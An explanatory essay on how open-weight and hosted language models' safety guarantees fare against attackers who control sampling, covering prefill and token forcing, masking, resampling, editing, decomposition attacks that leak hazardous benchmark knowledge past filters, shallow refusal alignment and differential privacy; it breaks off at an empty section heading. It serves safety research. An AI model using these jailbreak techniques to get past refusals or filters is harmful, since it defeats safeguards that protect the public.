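# Which safety properties of a language model survive an attacker who controls sampling

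## What it means to control a model's sampling

A large language model takes text and computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. A separate, much simpler procedure, the sampler, picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and passes the longer text back to the model. This process repeats for each token, so a 500-token answer takes 500 rounds.

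Companies that serve models over the internet run both the model and the sampler on their own computers. Someone who has downloaded a model runs both at home, and can rewrite the sampler in a few lines of code so that it picks a particular token, discards a token and draws again, or changes an earlier word in the answer. This is called sampling control, and it leaves the model itself unchanged. The question here is which of a model's safety properties, such as refusing to help with weapons, still hold against someone who controls sampling.

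### From scores to words

Write x for the user's request and y_1, y_2 and so on for the tokens of the answer. In the notation of Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, the model supplies at each step t the quantity

p(y_t | x, y_<t)

which is the probability of token y_t given the request and all the tokens already in the answer. The request and the answer so far make up the prefix. Multiplying these quantities together, one for each position, gives the probability of a whole answer. The formula has no term for who wrote y_<t. If a person typed those tokens, the model computes the next probabilities from them exactly as it would from its own.

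The probabilities start out as raw scores, or logits, one for each token in the vocabulary. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Grammar Guides the Attack*, give the usual conversion. If z_i is the score of token i, then its probability is

p(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where the sum runs over the vocabulary and T is the temperature, a number that whoever runs the sampler chooses. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the leading token and a high one spreads it out. Many samplers also cut off the unlikely tokens. Top-k truncation keeps the k likeliest tokens, sets the rest to zero and rescales. Top-p truncation goes down the ranking from the likeliest token and stops once the probabilities it has collected add up to at least p.

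We can see what refusal training does to these numbers in a toy example. Suppose a model's vocabulary is only four words: *sorry*, *sure*, *butler* and *gardener*. It has learned the plot of a detective story, and its maker does not want it to give away the ending. In the request x, a user asks who did it. Before refusal training, the scores for the first word of the reply are 1, 2, 1 and 0, in that order. Suppose the training raises the score of *sorry* to 6 and changes nothing else.

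| First word | Before refusal training | After it | After it, with T = 2 | After it, with *sorry* forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sorry | 20% | 97.3% | 79% | 0% |
| sure | 53% | 1.8% | 11% | 67% |
| butler | 20% | 0.7% | 6% | 24% |
| gardener | 7% | 0.2% | 4% | 9% |

With an ordinary sampler at temperature 1, the model now declines 97 times in 100. If the maker also sets top-p to 0.95, only *sorry* passes the threshold, every other word's probability drops to zero, and a user will never see anything else. The other three words have kept their scores, though, so if *sorry* is forbidden, the model chooses among them in the same proportions as before. Real training shifts many scores at many positions, and a model can phrase a refusal in many ways, so banning one word would not restore the original model as neatly. The toy example still broadly resembles real safety training, which, as Struppek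 and colleagues describe it, often teaches a model to put high probability on refusal tokens immediately after a harmful prompt.

### The attacker's operations

**Forcing a token.** The attacker replaces the sampler's first k tokens with their own, and the model then supplies the distribution for the next token, p(y_{k+1} | x, ŷ_1, …, ŷ_k), where the hats mark the inserted tokens. A prefill is an opening that the user writes in the model's place. In the toy example, suppose the model gives *butler* a probability of 90% once the answer begins with *sure*. Without forcing, *sure* has a probability of 0.018, so the model produces "sure butler" with probability 0.018 × 0.9, or about 1.6%. Forcing *sure* raises that probability to 90%.

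**Masking.** The attacker sets the scores of unwanted tokens to minus infinity, which makes their probability zero, and samples from the remaining tokens. The last column of the table shows a mask on one word. Software developers also use masks routinely, to keep a model's output in a fixed format that another program can read. Zhang and colleagues list the common kinds: a choice from a fixed list, a text pattern, a schema for the data format JSON, and a full grammar. At each step, the software works out which tokens the format still permits and masks the others. If a mask permits only one token, that token is forced.

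An attacker who uses **resampling** leaves the model's probabilities unchanged and draws repeatedly until a useful output appears. At temperature 1 and without truncation, the toy model gives a first word other than *sorry* about once in 37 draws, and a hundred draws contain at least one such answer with probability 93%. The attacker also needs a checker, which is some way to recognise the output they want. Checking that an answer lacks the word *sorry* is trivial, but checking whether the butler did it may be much harder.

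An attacker who controls sampling can stop the model partway through an output, delete or rewrite some of the text, and have the model continue from the edited version. For example, if an answer turns into a refusal at the fortieth token, the attacker can delete everything from that token on and sample a different token in its place.

Together these amount to being able to read the model's next-token distribution after any prefix. For any request x and string s, the attacker can force the tokens of s, after which the model's next-token distribution is p(· | x, s). An attacker running the model on their own machine can read the probabilities directly, since the program computes all of them anyway. One who sees only sampled tokens can estimate the probabilities by drawing the next token many times and counting. This is slower, and estimating the 1.8% for *sure* to within a tenth of its value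 (one standard error) takes about 5,500 draws. If somebody else has fixed a top-p cut-off, no number of draws will reveal the probabilities of the tokens it excludes.

Conversely, someone who can look up p(· | x, s) for every x and s can carry out the four operations without further privileges. Forcing is a lookup with a longer s, and editing is a lookup with a different s. To mask, they set entries to zero and rescale the rest. To resample, they draw from the same distribution again. So one can think of the model as a fixed table, far too large to write down, with a row for every possible prefix. Someone who controls sampling can read any row, including those that the model's probabilities make an ordinary user unlikely to reach.

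### The ladder of access

A person's control over sampling depends on where the model runs and what its provider exposes. Each level of access described below includes the abilities of the levels before it.

| Access | What it adds | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | Writing the request | Users of a chat website or app |
| Partial sampling control | Some masks, some sampler settings, on some models a prefill | Developers who call a hosted model through an API |
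| Full sampling control | The next-token distribution after any prefix | The provider, and customers of any API that exposes this much |
| Activations | Reading and changing the model's internal numbers as it runs | The provider's researchers, and anyone running a copy |
| Weights | Changing the model permanently, for example by fine-tuning | The developer, and anyone with a copy |

Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, defines open weights as trained weights that a developer releases for anyone to download and run. DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi are well-known open-weight families. Lambert contrasts open weights with models such as Claude and GPT, which are available only through an API. An API lets other people's programs send requests to a model on the provider's machines.

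Anyone who downloads the weights of a model such as Kimi can edit its weights and activations as well as control its sampling. Withstanding sampling control is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a defence of an open-weight model. For a hosted model, sampling control can be the whole threat, because an API may let customers write part of the answer or constrain its tokens while the weights stay on the provider's servers.

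### Why providers hold on to the sampler

Anthropic's view of prefill has changed. *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, an earlier page of its developer documentation, recommended the technique as a way to skip preambles, enforce formats and keep Claude in character during role-play. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, announced that developers could no longer supply an incomplete response for the model to continue, and described the mechanism as "a significant avenue for misuse in prior models".

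Anthropic's current *Prompting best practices* confirms that, from the Claude 4.6 models on, a request that ends with a partly written answer returns an error. It explains that models now follow instructions well enough to make most prefills unnecessary, and doesn't mention misuse as a reason. Both reasons may well be true. The page lists getting around unnecessary refusals as one of the things developers used prefill for, and the same technique will also get around necessary ones. Struppek and colleagues used forced openings to obtain harmful answers from every open-weight model they tested.

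The withdrawal is also partial. Older Claude models still accept a prefill, including Claude Haiku 4.5, which the documentation still lists as current. Developers can still impose an output schema, which is a mask, and OpenAI and Google also allow this. Developers can also still give a model an invented conversation in which it has already cooperated. Anthropic concedes that Opus 4.6 remains vulnerable to this, though less so than other models.

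Two later restrictions also limit customers' freedom to choose the prefix or how to sample from it. According to Anthropic's migration guide, from Claude Opus 4.7 on, the API rejects any request that sets temperature, top-p or top-k to a value other than the default. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a check on edits to a conversation. The API sends Claude's reasoning to developers as encrypted blocks, which their programs return with the next message. It now gives an error if the instructions, tools or messages before a block have changed, unless the developer agrees to drop the block. The check covers all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and accounts opened since the end of August 2026 on several slightly older models. The stated motive for the check is to prevent distillation, the training of a rival model on Claude's outputs. By editing the earlier conversation, a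 user could induce Claude to print the reasoning that the encryption was supposed to hide. This is a commercial worry as well as a safety one, so the three restrictions should not all be read as defences against dangerous answers.

In the tests for the Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic's automated auditor, itself a language model, could still write partial answers for Claude to continue, and could rewind a conversation and try again. Anthropic instructed the grading model not to count output from a partial prefill as an opportunity for real-world misuse, since the public could not prefill Claude's answers. That rule is reasonable for a hosted model, but the same transcripts would have counted if Anthropic had released the weights.

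### When the attacker is the host

The provider of a hosted model can add further protection outside the model by filtering incoming requests and outgoing text. For instance, Anthropic runs classifiers for cybersecurity requests around Claude Opus 5 and lets developers send blocked requests to an older model. A filter on outgoing text is useful even against a customer with considerable control over sampling, because it checks the finished text regardless of how it was sampled. The provider can also close an abuser's account.

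None of this is included with the weights. A filter is a separate program, and a person who runs the model at home doesn't have to run it. Struppek and colleagues conclude that open-weight models must rely primarily on safeguards inside the model.

How much this matters depends on how capable downloadable models are, and they are close behind the best. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag as the number of days open-weight models took to match proprietary models' earlier scores. On 3 December 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI, using its own capability index, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Both measure general ability, and the lag in any one dangerous skill could be longer or shorter. If the pattern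 holds, capabilities that providers now guard with filters and a restricted API will be available on private machines without those safeguards within about half a year.

The remaining defences are those that developers try to build into the model itself, and they fall into four families. Refusal-based safety trains the model to decline harmful requests but leaves it with the knowledge needed to answer them. Representation-level defences disrupt or reshape the model's internal activations when it processes harmful content, so that it cannot continue coherently even if it has begun to comply. Unlearning trains a finished model further to remove chosen knowledge. Data filtering leaves dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it.

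## Which guarantees are well defined when every token can be forced

The simplest guarantee a developer could make about a dangerous text S is that the model never outputs it. No model can meet this guarantee if an attacker controls sampling, because the attacker can force every token of S in order. This leaks nothing, though, because the attacker must already know S to force it.

Researchers on copyright ran into the same difficulty. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) considers a user who pastes a protected text into the request and asks the model to print it. A model that never trained on the text will print it too, which the paper compares to pasting the text into a word processor. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025) separates the user's part from the model's by fixing the user's procedure before choosing the training data.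 If the same procedure recovers a protected text from whatever dataset we then choose, the user can't have supplied the text, so it came from the model.

A coherent guarantee therefore has to be about what the model gives the attacker beyond what they already had. To state one, we need a way to measure how much the model adds.

### Counting in bits

One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Picking one item out of 2^b equally likely items takes b bits. Each time an attacker interferes with the sampler, they also make a choice, and we can count its bits.

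Forcing a token of probability p supplies log2(1/p) bits. In the detective example, *sure* has a probability of 1.8% after refusal training, so forcing it supplies 5.8 bits. Forcing a token that the model was certain to produce supplies none. A mask that leaves tokens with a total probability of m supplies log2(1/m) bits, or 5.2 bits for the mask on *sorry*. An attacker who draws N samples and keeps one supplies at most log2 N bits, the number needed to identify the kept sample. For a hundred samples, this is 6.6 bits. Rewriting part of an answer counts as forcing the new tokens.

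The bits an attacker supplies need not contain any information about the secret. Someone who has never read the novel can still type *sure*, which supplies 5.8 bits unrelated to the butler. The gain in information about the secret depends on how much more likely the right answer becomes afterwards. With two suspects, someone who hasn't read the book would give the butler a 50% chance. Once *sure* is in place, the model assigns him 90%, a gain of log2(0.9/0.5), or 0.85 bits. Refusal training forced the attacker to supply 5.8 bits that anyone could have supplied, but it didn't reduce the 0.85-bit gain.

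A longer secret gives a better idea of the scale. Suppose a shop generates a voucher code of eight random characters from an alphabet of 32. Each character holds 5 bits, so the code holds 40, and there are 2^40 possible codes, about 1.1 trillion. Sampling from a model that never saw the code is blind guessing, and the attacker faces about 2^40 guesses. Now suppose a second model met the code in training and, after a harmless opening such as *the code is*, gives it a probability of 2^-10. The code then turns up about once in 1,000 samples. The attacker still needs a checker, such as the shop's checkout page, but the model has contributed

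log2(2^-10 / 2^-40) = 30 bits

which is the logarithm of its probability for the code divided by the probability under a model that never saw it. The attacker finds the other 10 bits by search.

An attacker who already knows part of the code learns less from the model. The table assumes that the second model gives each of the eight correct characters the same probability, which works out to 42%.

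| Situation | Bits the attacker already knows | Bits the model contributes | Bits left to search | Expected draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model never saw the code | 0 | 0 | 40 | 1.1 trillion |
| Model saw the code | 0 | 30 | 10 | 1,024 |
| Model saw the code, attacker forces the first four characters correctly | 20 | 15 | 5 | 32 |
| Attacker forces the whole code | 40 | 0 | 0 | none |

The number of draws also depends on the checker. If the checkout page confirmed one character at a time, the attacker could keep each correct character, delete each wrong one and draw again. The second model would then yield the code in about 19 draws instead of 1,000. But the model that never saw the code would also yield it, in about 256 draws, because the page's confirmations reveal the code. A fair measure of the model's contribution therefore uses the same checker for both models.

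### Four candidates

The table lists four guarantees that a developer might try to offer. They differ mainly in whether they quantify over requests, partial answers, ways of using the model, or attacks within a budget. η is a small probability. Forcing and editing share a column because in both cases the attacker just chooses the prefix.

| Guarantee | Promise | Under forcing and editing | Under resampling |
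|---|---|---|---|
| Per-sample | For every request, one answer from the developer's own sampler is harmful with probability at most η | No protection | N draws can multiply the risk by N |
| Every-prefix | For every request and every partial answer, one continuation is harmful with probability at most η | Holds | N draws can multiply the risk by N |
| Reference | For every way of using the model, any result is at most 2^k times as likely as with a model retrained without the material | Holds | Holds |
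| Cost | For every attack within a stated budget, the attacker obtains the secret with probability at most η | Holds | Holds up to the budget |

The lower two rows look much better than the upper two, but a developer will find them much harder to establish.

### A low probability per sample

Ordinary safety testing measures something close to the per-sample guarantee. A tester sends harmful requests to the model, samples answers at the usual settings and counts the bad ones. The result depends on both the model and the sampler. With top-p at 0.95, the toy model always opens with *sorry*, so it passes a first-word test with η = 0, but that result may no longer hold if an attacker removes the cut-off. Even with the sampler unchanged, a harmful answer with a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing in each sample has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 10,000 samples. A later section covers how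 leakage grows with the number of samples.

Lin, Suri and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Jailbreak Oracle*, turn the per-sample question into a precise decision problem. They fix a model M, a request x, a decoding strategy D (the sampler and its settings) and a judge J that returns 1 for a harmful answer. The problem is to decide whether there exists an answer r such that

Pr_D(r | M, x) ≥ τ(|r|) and J(x, r) = 1

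where |r| is the answer's length in tokens. Any particular long answer has a minute probability, so a fixed threshold would rule out everything except very short answers. Lin and colleagues therefore set τ(n) = ε · L_n, where L_n is the expected probability of the first n tokens of an answer that the same sampler draws for the same request. Setting ε to 0.01, for instance, means looking for harmful answers down to a hundredth of the typical likelihood.

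An oracle for this problem returns either "Sat", with a harmful answer as a witness, or "Unsat". "Sat" is a proof because anyone can inspect the witness. Under top-k sampling with k = 10, there are up to 10^20 possible 20-token answers, too many to check, so in practice "Unsat" means only that a search of a certain size found no harmful answer.

Against an attacker who controls sampling, even a perfect "Unsat" would offer little protection, because it holds for one request and one decoding strategy, and the attacker may change both. "Sat" is also limited, because plain sampling at temperature 1 gives every string some positive probability. If ε is small enough, the answer is therefore "Sat" for any request that has a harmful answer. The search then uses the judge to pick the witness from an enormous number of strings, so much of the information in the witness may come from the search. A judge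 that looks for willingness and ignores accuracy would accept a confident answer with the wrong voucher code. "Sat" proves that the model can produce text the judge objects to, but we would need to compare the model with a reference model to know how much it contributed.

### A safe continuation after every prefix

The obvious fix is to extend the guarantee to every partial answer s, so that the probability of a harmful continuation under p(· | x, s) is at most η for all x and all s. This covers both forcing and editing. Training for refusal at every depth is meant to achieve this by teaching the model to return to refusing after any harmful partial answer, however long.

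For this guarantee, a continuation must count as harmful only if it adds something harmful to what is already in the prompt x and the forced prefix s. Otherwise, any model that can copy text would violate the guarantee, because an attacker can put harmful text in the prefix and ask for a second copy. The guarantee is also hard to test, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^50 different openings of ten tokens.

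Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove that under certain assumptions there is always a prefix that breaks the model's good behaviour. They score each sentence for some behaviour, such as politeness, from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). They then assume that the model's distribution over texts is a mixture of a badly behaved part and a well behaved part,

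P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊

with three conditions:

- The weight α of the bad part is greater than zero, though it may be tiny.
- The bad part's expected score is at most γ, a negative number, after every possible prompt.
- The two parts remain distinguishable. On text drawn from P₋, each further sentence is more likely under P₋ than under P₊, by more than β on average in the logarithm of the ratio.

Then for any ε > 0 there is a prompt of length

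(1/β) · (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

in sentences, with natural logarithms, after which the whole model's expected score is below γ + ε.

Before any prompt, the odds of the bad part are α to 1 − α. By Bayes' rule, a sentence that the bad part would readily write and the good part would not raises those odds, typically by a factor of at least e^β, so a handful of such sentences can overcome a very small α. For models in the Llama family, Wolf and colleagues estimate β at 5 to 20 and log(1/α) at 18 to 30, which puts the bad part's weight roughly between one in 66 million and one in 10 trillion. Even with a weight that small, the formula gives a prompt of one to seven sentences for ε = 0.1.

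Their experiments roughly agree with this. They could not extract the true bad part from a model, so they fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B chat to show disagreeable behaviour and prompted the original model with the copy's text. The fitted curve predicted that the original would become disagreeable after about three sentences, close to what they observed. They also prove that returning the best-behaved of n answers lengthens the required prompt by only log(n)/β sentences.

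The theorem assumes that the bad part of the model behaves badly after every prompt. If a developer trained a model that recovers from every prefix, it would have no such part, and the theorem would not apply. Wolf and colleagues have therefore proved that making bad behaviour rare is not enough while a distinguishable source of it remains in the model, but they have not proved that refusal at every depth is impossible. Their result also concerns behaviour, not knowledge. A prompt might bring out a persona that tries to reveal the voucher code, but if the model never saw the code, it still has to guess among 2^40 possibilities.

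The every-prefix guarantee can also hold while the attacker gets what they want. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, distinguish two kinds of attacker. A security adversary wants the model to produce an output from a forbidden set, and either succeeds or fails. An inferential adversary wants to learn the answer to a forbidden question, and may do so by putting together answers that are each harmless. They measure success by the attacker's belief in the correct answer before and after the exchange:

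leakage = p_after · log(p_after / p_before)

A test of this idea used biology and chemistry questions that a safety classifier had flagged, taken from WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark that serves as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. A small model broke each question into innocent-looking parts, sent them to a larger model behind input and output filters, and combined the replies. With Mistral-7B as the small model, average leakage on biology was 0.95, compared with 0.43 for an established jailbreaking method. The filters flagged an average of 0.34 exchanges per attack, typically out of six, compared with 1.15 for the jailbreak. On chemistry, leakage was 0.48 compared with 0.32, a difference that could be due to chance. A judge that reads one answer at a time cannot rule out this kind of attack.

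The logarithm in their formula is the bits measure from the voucher example, but they multiply it by the attacker's final belief because a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% seems less dangerous than a rise from 10% to 90%, although the ratio is the same. This weighting is reasonable for an attacker with no checker, but it can badly understate the danger when the attacker has one. The model that gives the voucher code a probability of 2^-10 contributes 30 bits, but the weighted formula reduces this to 30/1,024, or about 0.03 bits. An attacker with access to the checkout page would still find the code after about 1,000 tries.

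Glukhov and colleagues also propose a defence with a provable bound on leakage. A mechanism between the model and the user withholds answers at random, often enough to keep the expected leakage per exchange below ε. Total leakage over k exchanges is at most kε plus a term for dependence between the answers. If the mechanism lets through a fraction t of the answers, honest users get only a fraction t of the model's usefulness. Like a filter on outgoing text, the mechanism protects only a hosted model.

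### No more than a reference model

The retrained reference is a model that the developer trains from scratch in the same way, but without the material at issue. Under a reference guarantee, having the real model is hardly better than having the reference. If an attacker supplies S and the model repeats it, that doesn't violate the guarantee, because the reference would repeat S too.

Vyas and colleagues give a version of this for single outputs, which they call near access-freeness. For a copyrighted work C, let safe_C be a model trained without access to C. In the stricter version of their definition, a model p is k-near access-free if, for every such work C, every prompt x and every set of outputs E,

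p(E | x) ≤ 2^k · safe_C(E | x)

With k = 5, a model could give the 40-bit voucher code a probability of at most 2^-35. The bound is in bits and uses the right baseline, but it protects less than it seems to against an attacker who controls sampling.

A bound on whole answers need not hold after a forced opening. For example, a reference model that was not trained on the detective story or to refuse requests opens with *sure* 53% of the time. It then picks a suspect by coin toss, so it produces "sure butler" with probability 27%. The refusal-trained model produces that answer with probability 1.6%, so it looks 17 times safer on whole answers. But if the attacker forces *sure* on both, the refusal-trained model names the butler 90% of the time and the reference 50%. In general, forcing an opening s can loosen the bound by a factor of safe_C(s | x) / p(s | x), which is large when safety training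 has made that opening rare. To withstand forcing, the definition would have to cover every pair of request and partial answer.

The protection may also be part of the sampler. One of the paper's algorithms draws an answer from an ordinary model and discards it if its probability under that model is more than 2^k times its probability under one of the safe models. Whoever runs the program can delete that check. Vyas and colleagues state explicitly that their definition concerns outputs, not weights, so a network could store its entire training set and still satisfy the definition as long as it never produced the protected works.

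The bound also weakens as outputs accumulate. Cohen proves that for any k above zero, there is a model that is k-near access-free relative to pure coin flips and still lets a user reconstruct the whole training set with probability above 99%. The number of queries grows only polynomially in the length of the data and in 1/k. For example, suppose a model answers a question about each bit of the voucher code by tossing a slightly loaded coin. Setting k = 0.1 allows the coin to show the correct bit 53.6% of the time. One answer gives the attacker almost no information, but the majority of 1,000 answers is right about 99% of the time, so the attacker can recover the bit without a checker.

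#### Differential privacy

We can avoid all three problems by bounding the weights instead of the outputs. Differential privacy does this. A training method T, which includes some random noise, is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set W of possible weights,

Pr[T(D) ∈ W] ≤ e^ε · Pr[T(D′) ∈ W] + δ

Training would have produced the same weights with nearly the same probability without the record. The post-processing theorem extends this bound to anything anyone does with the weights. *DP-MIND* (2026) gives the version from Dwork and Roth's textbook, in which any further computation, random or not, keeps the same ε and δ if it reaches the private data only through the private output. To prove this, suppose a deterministic procedure f turns weights into a result. The result falls in a set E exactly when the weights fall in the set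 that f maps into E, and the definition of differential privacy already bounds the probability of every set of weights. If f uses random numbers, averaging over them preserves the bound.

*Dual-Priv Pruning* (2025) points out that computing a model's prediction is one such f. Forcing a token, drawing a million samples, rewinding an answer and fine-tuning the model are others. The bound doesn't weaken as outputs accumulate, because the attacker already received everything when they downloaded the weights.

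*VaultGemma* (Sinha and McKenna, 2025) describes a one-billion-parameter model with this guarantee, which Google trained from scratch with differential privacy and released with open weights. One record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, ε is at most 2, and δ is at most 1.1 × 10^-10. Suppose our voucher code appeared in exactly one training sequence, and an attacker with a checker makes 1,024 guesses. If the model had been trained without that sequence, the attacker would succeed with probability 1,024/2^40, or about one in a billion. With the sequence included, the probability is at most e^2 (about 7.4) times that, plus δ, or about one in 140 million. For the unprotected model in the voucher example, the probability of producing the code in the same number of draws was 63%. The probabilities here are taken over both the noise in training and the randomness in the attacker's guesses.

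The privacy has a price in ability. Sinha and McKenna compare VaultGemma's usefulness to that of non-private models from about five years earlier.

The guarantee also depends on what counts as a record. If the same code appears in several sequences, an attacker can learn from all of them, and each copy multiplies the permitted factor by e^2. Five copies allow a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. With fourteen copies the factor exceeds 2^40, and the bound no longer rules anything out. *Differentially Private Language Models Benefit from Public Pre-training* (2020) applies the same reasoning to people, since someone who contributed s sentences needs a guarantee that covers all s together.

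Sinha and McKenna acknowledge this limit. They write that if a fact occurs in a single sequence, VaultGemma essentially hasn't learned it, but if many sequences bear on the fact, the model will in general be able to provide it. When they gave the model 50 tokens from a training document, they found no detectable memorisation of the next 50. Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, ran a similar test on about 14,500 passages that occur at least five times in the Pile, a public text collection. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly in one attempt and 9.8% in five. The non-private Gemma 2 2B completed 10.9% and 13.6%, but it is also twice the size, and larger models tend to memorise more. Diwan and colleagues couldn't inspect VaultGemma's training data, but one would expect their result from a guarantee that covers one sequence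 at a time.

It may be impossible to divide text cleanly into records. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) argues that differential privacy protects a person only as much as withholding that person's own data would, but other people's messages may contain the same secret. Cohen's theorem for copyright requires that at most one item in the dataset derive from each protected work. Cohen thinks this is feasible for tens of thousands of items but "hopeless" for the data a foundation model needs.

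Dangerous knowledge is usually widespread. A laboratory method may appear in textbooks, papers and forum posts, so removing any one of them would change little. A developer could define the record as everything written on the method, but differential privacy would then require the weights to come out nearly the same with or without all of that text. It would be simpler to filter the text out of the training data.

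Even a perfect reference guarantee does not limit how dangerous the reference model is. A model retrained without documents on some weapon may still know general chemistry, and the inferential adversary of Glukhov and colleagues assembles such ordinary knowledge. They measure the attacker's gain over what the attacker knew before using any model. That gain can be large even when the gain over a model without the removed material, which is what a reference guarantee measures, is zero.

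### A minimum cost of recovery

A developer who can't show that a model contributes nothing may still try to show that extracting its contribution takes a lot of resources. This guarantee covers every attack that stays within a set limit on draws, checks, computing time or money, including attacks that use forcing, resampling, editing or any other manipulation of the sampler.

The attacker's budget has to include the work of checking candidates. In the voucher example, the second model leaves about 1,000 candidates. If a web page tests each one in a second, the search takes 17 minutes. If each test took a week in a laboratory, the search would take about 20 years, although the model contributes 30 bits in both cases. The budget also has to be compared with what the attacker could do without the model. A cost of $10,000 gives no protection if a library offers the same thing free, and it would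 be a loss of security if the attacker previously had no way to get it at any price.

It is hard to prove a lower bound on the effort recovery takes. A successful attack gives an upper bound, and a failed attack shows only that one method didn't work. Cryptographers get lower bounds by assuming that certain mathematical problems are hard. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) applies such assumptions to language models, with a result that favours the attacker. It uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to set but take a long, fixed amount of computation to solve. A harmful instruction can be hidden in a puzzle that the model has enough computation to solve but a faster filter doesn't. If such puzzles exist, one can construct a model and a source of harmful prompts such that no filter much faster than the model can tell those prompts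 from innocent ones.

The theorem rules out a general proof that a filter using little compute will make any model safe, so even a host has no such guarantee. The model constructed for the proof is contrived, though, and the theorem doesn't show that filters around existing models fail.

For open-weight models, developers can only measure how much effort it takes to extract the knowledge, and their estimates are only as good as the attacks they test. An estimate based on sampling attacks alone may be far too high, since someone who holds the weights might recover the same knowledge with less effort by fine-tuning.

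## Why refusal fails when the attacker writes the opening

Refusal training leaves a model's knowledge in place, so it protects that knowledge only until an attacker gets past the refusal. On most open-weight models, the attacker can do this easily by writing the first words of the answer and letting the model continue. Forcing *sure* in the detective example worked the same way, raising the probability of "sure butler" from 1.6% to 90%.

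### Shallow alignment

The usual name for this weakness comes from *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024), which compared safety-trained chat models with their base models. The paper tested Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, both long since superseded, on HEx-PHI, a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions. The safety-trained Llama began 96% of its replies with one of two stock refusal phrases.

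Qi and colleagues then forced base models, which had no safety training, to begin their answers with refusal phrases. The Llama base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions when it wrote its own opening, but only 2.1% to 16.4% after a forced refusal phrase, depending on the phrase. The Gemma base model's rate fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. A model trained on enough ordinary text can already continue a refusal once it has begun, so safety training can make a model look safe just by teaching it to begin one.

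To see whether training had done more than that, Qi and colleagues took a set of harmful answers and compared the two models' next-token distributions at each position. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ_i p_trained(i) · log(p_trained(i) / p_base(i))

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. It is zero when the distributions are identical. The divergence was large at the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards, so a few words into a harmful answer, the safety-trained model predicted nearly the same text as the base model. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment. It leads one to expect that a forced opening will work, and it did. As they forced more tokens of a harmful answer, the share of harmful continuations rose from near zero to over 50%.

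"Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" argues that refusal fails in this case because of how developers train for safety. People who write example answers don't naturally write ones that start to help and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model is rewarded only for answers it produces itself. Once it reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never reaches the middle of a harmful answer, so training has little there to penalise.

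### Autoregressive consistency

A refusal in the training data can run to hundreds of tokens, and training covers every one of them. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, argue that training still doesn't change the model's predictions of the later tokens because the base model can already predict them.

They call the property autoregressive consistency. A base model has it on a set of requests x and answers y if, for every such pair and every ε > 0, there is a position t_c such that for all later positions t

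p_base(y_{t+1} | x, y_1, …, y_t) > 1 − ε

Lyu and colleagues assume that, far enough into the refusals and harmful answers in the safety-training data, the model assigns each next token a probability close to 1.

Training a model on a token pushes up that token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives it. In the detective example, *sorry* has a probability of 20% before refusal training, so the push on its score is 0.8. Suppose we add words to the vocabulary so that a refusal can continue past *sorry*, and the model before refusal training gives the next word a probability of 99%. The push on that word's score is then 0.01, or 80 times weaker.

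The general argument goes as follows.

1. The softmax turns scores z into probabilities p. Its derivatives form a matrix A with p_i(1 − p_i) on the diagonal and −p_i·p_j everywhere else.
2. All eigenvalues of A lie between 0 and 1, so the sum of its squared entries is at most its trace, which is 1 − Σ p_i². If one token has a probability above 1 − ε, the trace is below 2ε. A small change in the scores then hardly moves the probabilities.
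3. By the chain rule, the derivative of the probabilities with respect to the model's weights is A times the derivative of the scores with respect to the weights. If the size of the latter is at most C, the size of the product is below C·√(2ε).
4. The loss for a token is −log p, whose gradient is the gradient of p divided by p. Each late token therefore adds less than C·√(2ε)/(1 − ε) to the training signal. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour one answer over another, has a gradient built from the same terms, with a bounded multiplier in front.
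5. After one small training step the late probabilities have barely moved. The model is still nearly certain at late positions, so the argument applies again with a slightly larger ε.

Repeating the last step gives the theorem. After a fixed number of small enough training steps, the model's predictions beyond t_c are still within a chosen tolerance of the base model's.

Lyu and colleagues tested the assumption on the base versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, using 256 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. For both kinds of answer, the probability of the next token rose steeply over the first few positions and then levelled off at around 0.5. They note that 0.5 is high for ordinary prose, where many wordings would do equally well, but they claim only a "soft" version of the property.

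The difference between 0.5 and nearly 1 matters a lot for the theorem, though. With ε = 0.5, step 2 bounds the sum of squared entries by 1, but that sum is below 1 for any distribution, so the bound adds no information. In the detective example, a later word at 50% would get a push of 0.5, which is far from negligible compared with 0.8 for *sorry*. The theorem also limits how far training can move the weights in total, and assumes that this is far enough to teach the model to refuse.

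The theorem is therefore only a reason to expect training to act mostly on the opening. The direct evidence that it does is still the divergence Qi and colleagues measured on two old models.

### Interrupting a refusal

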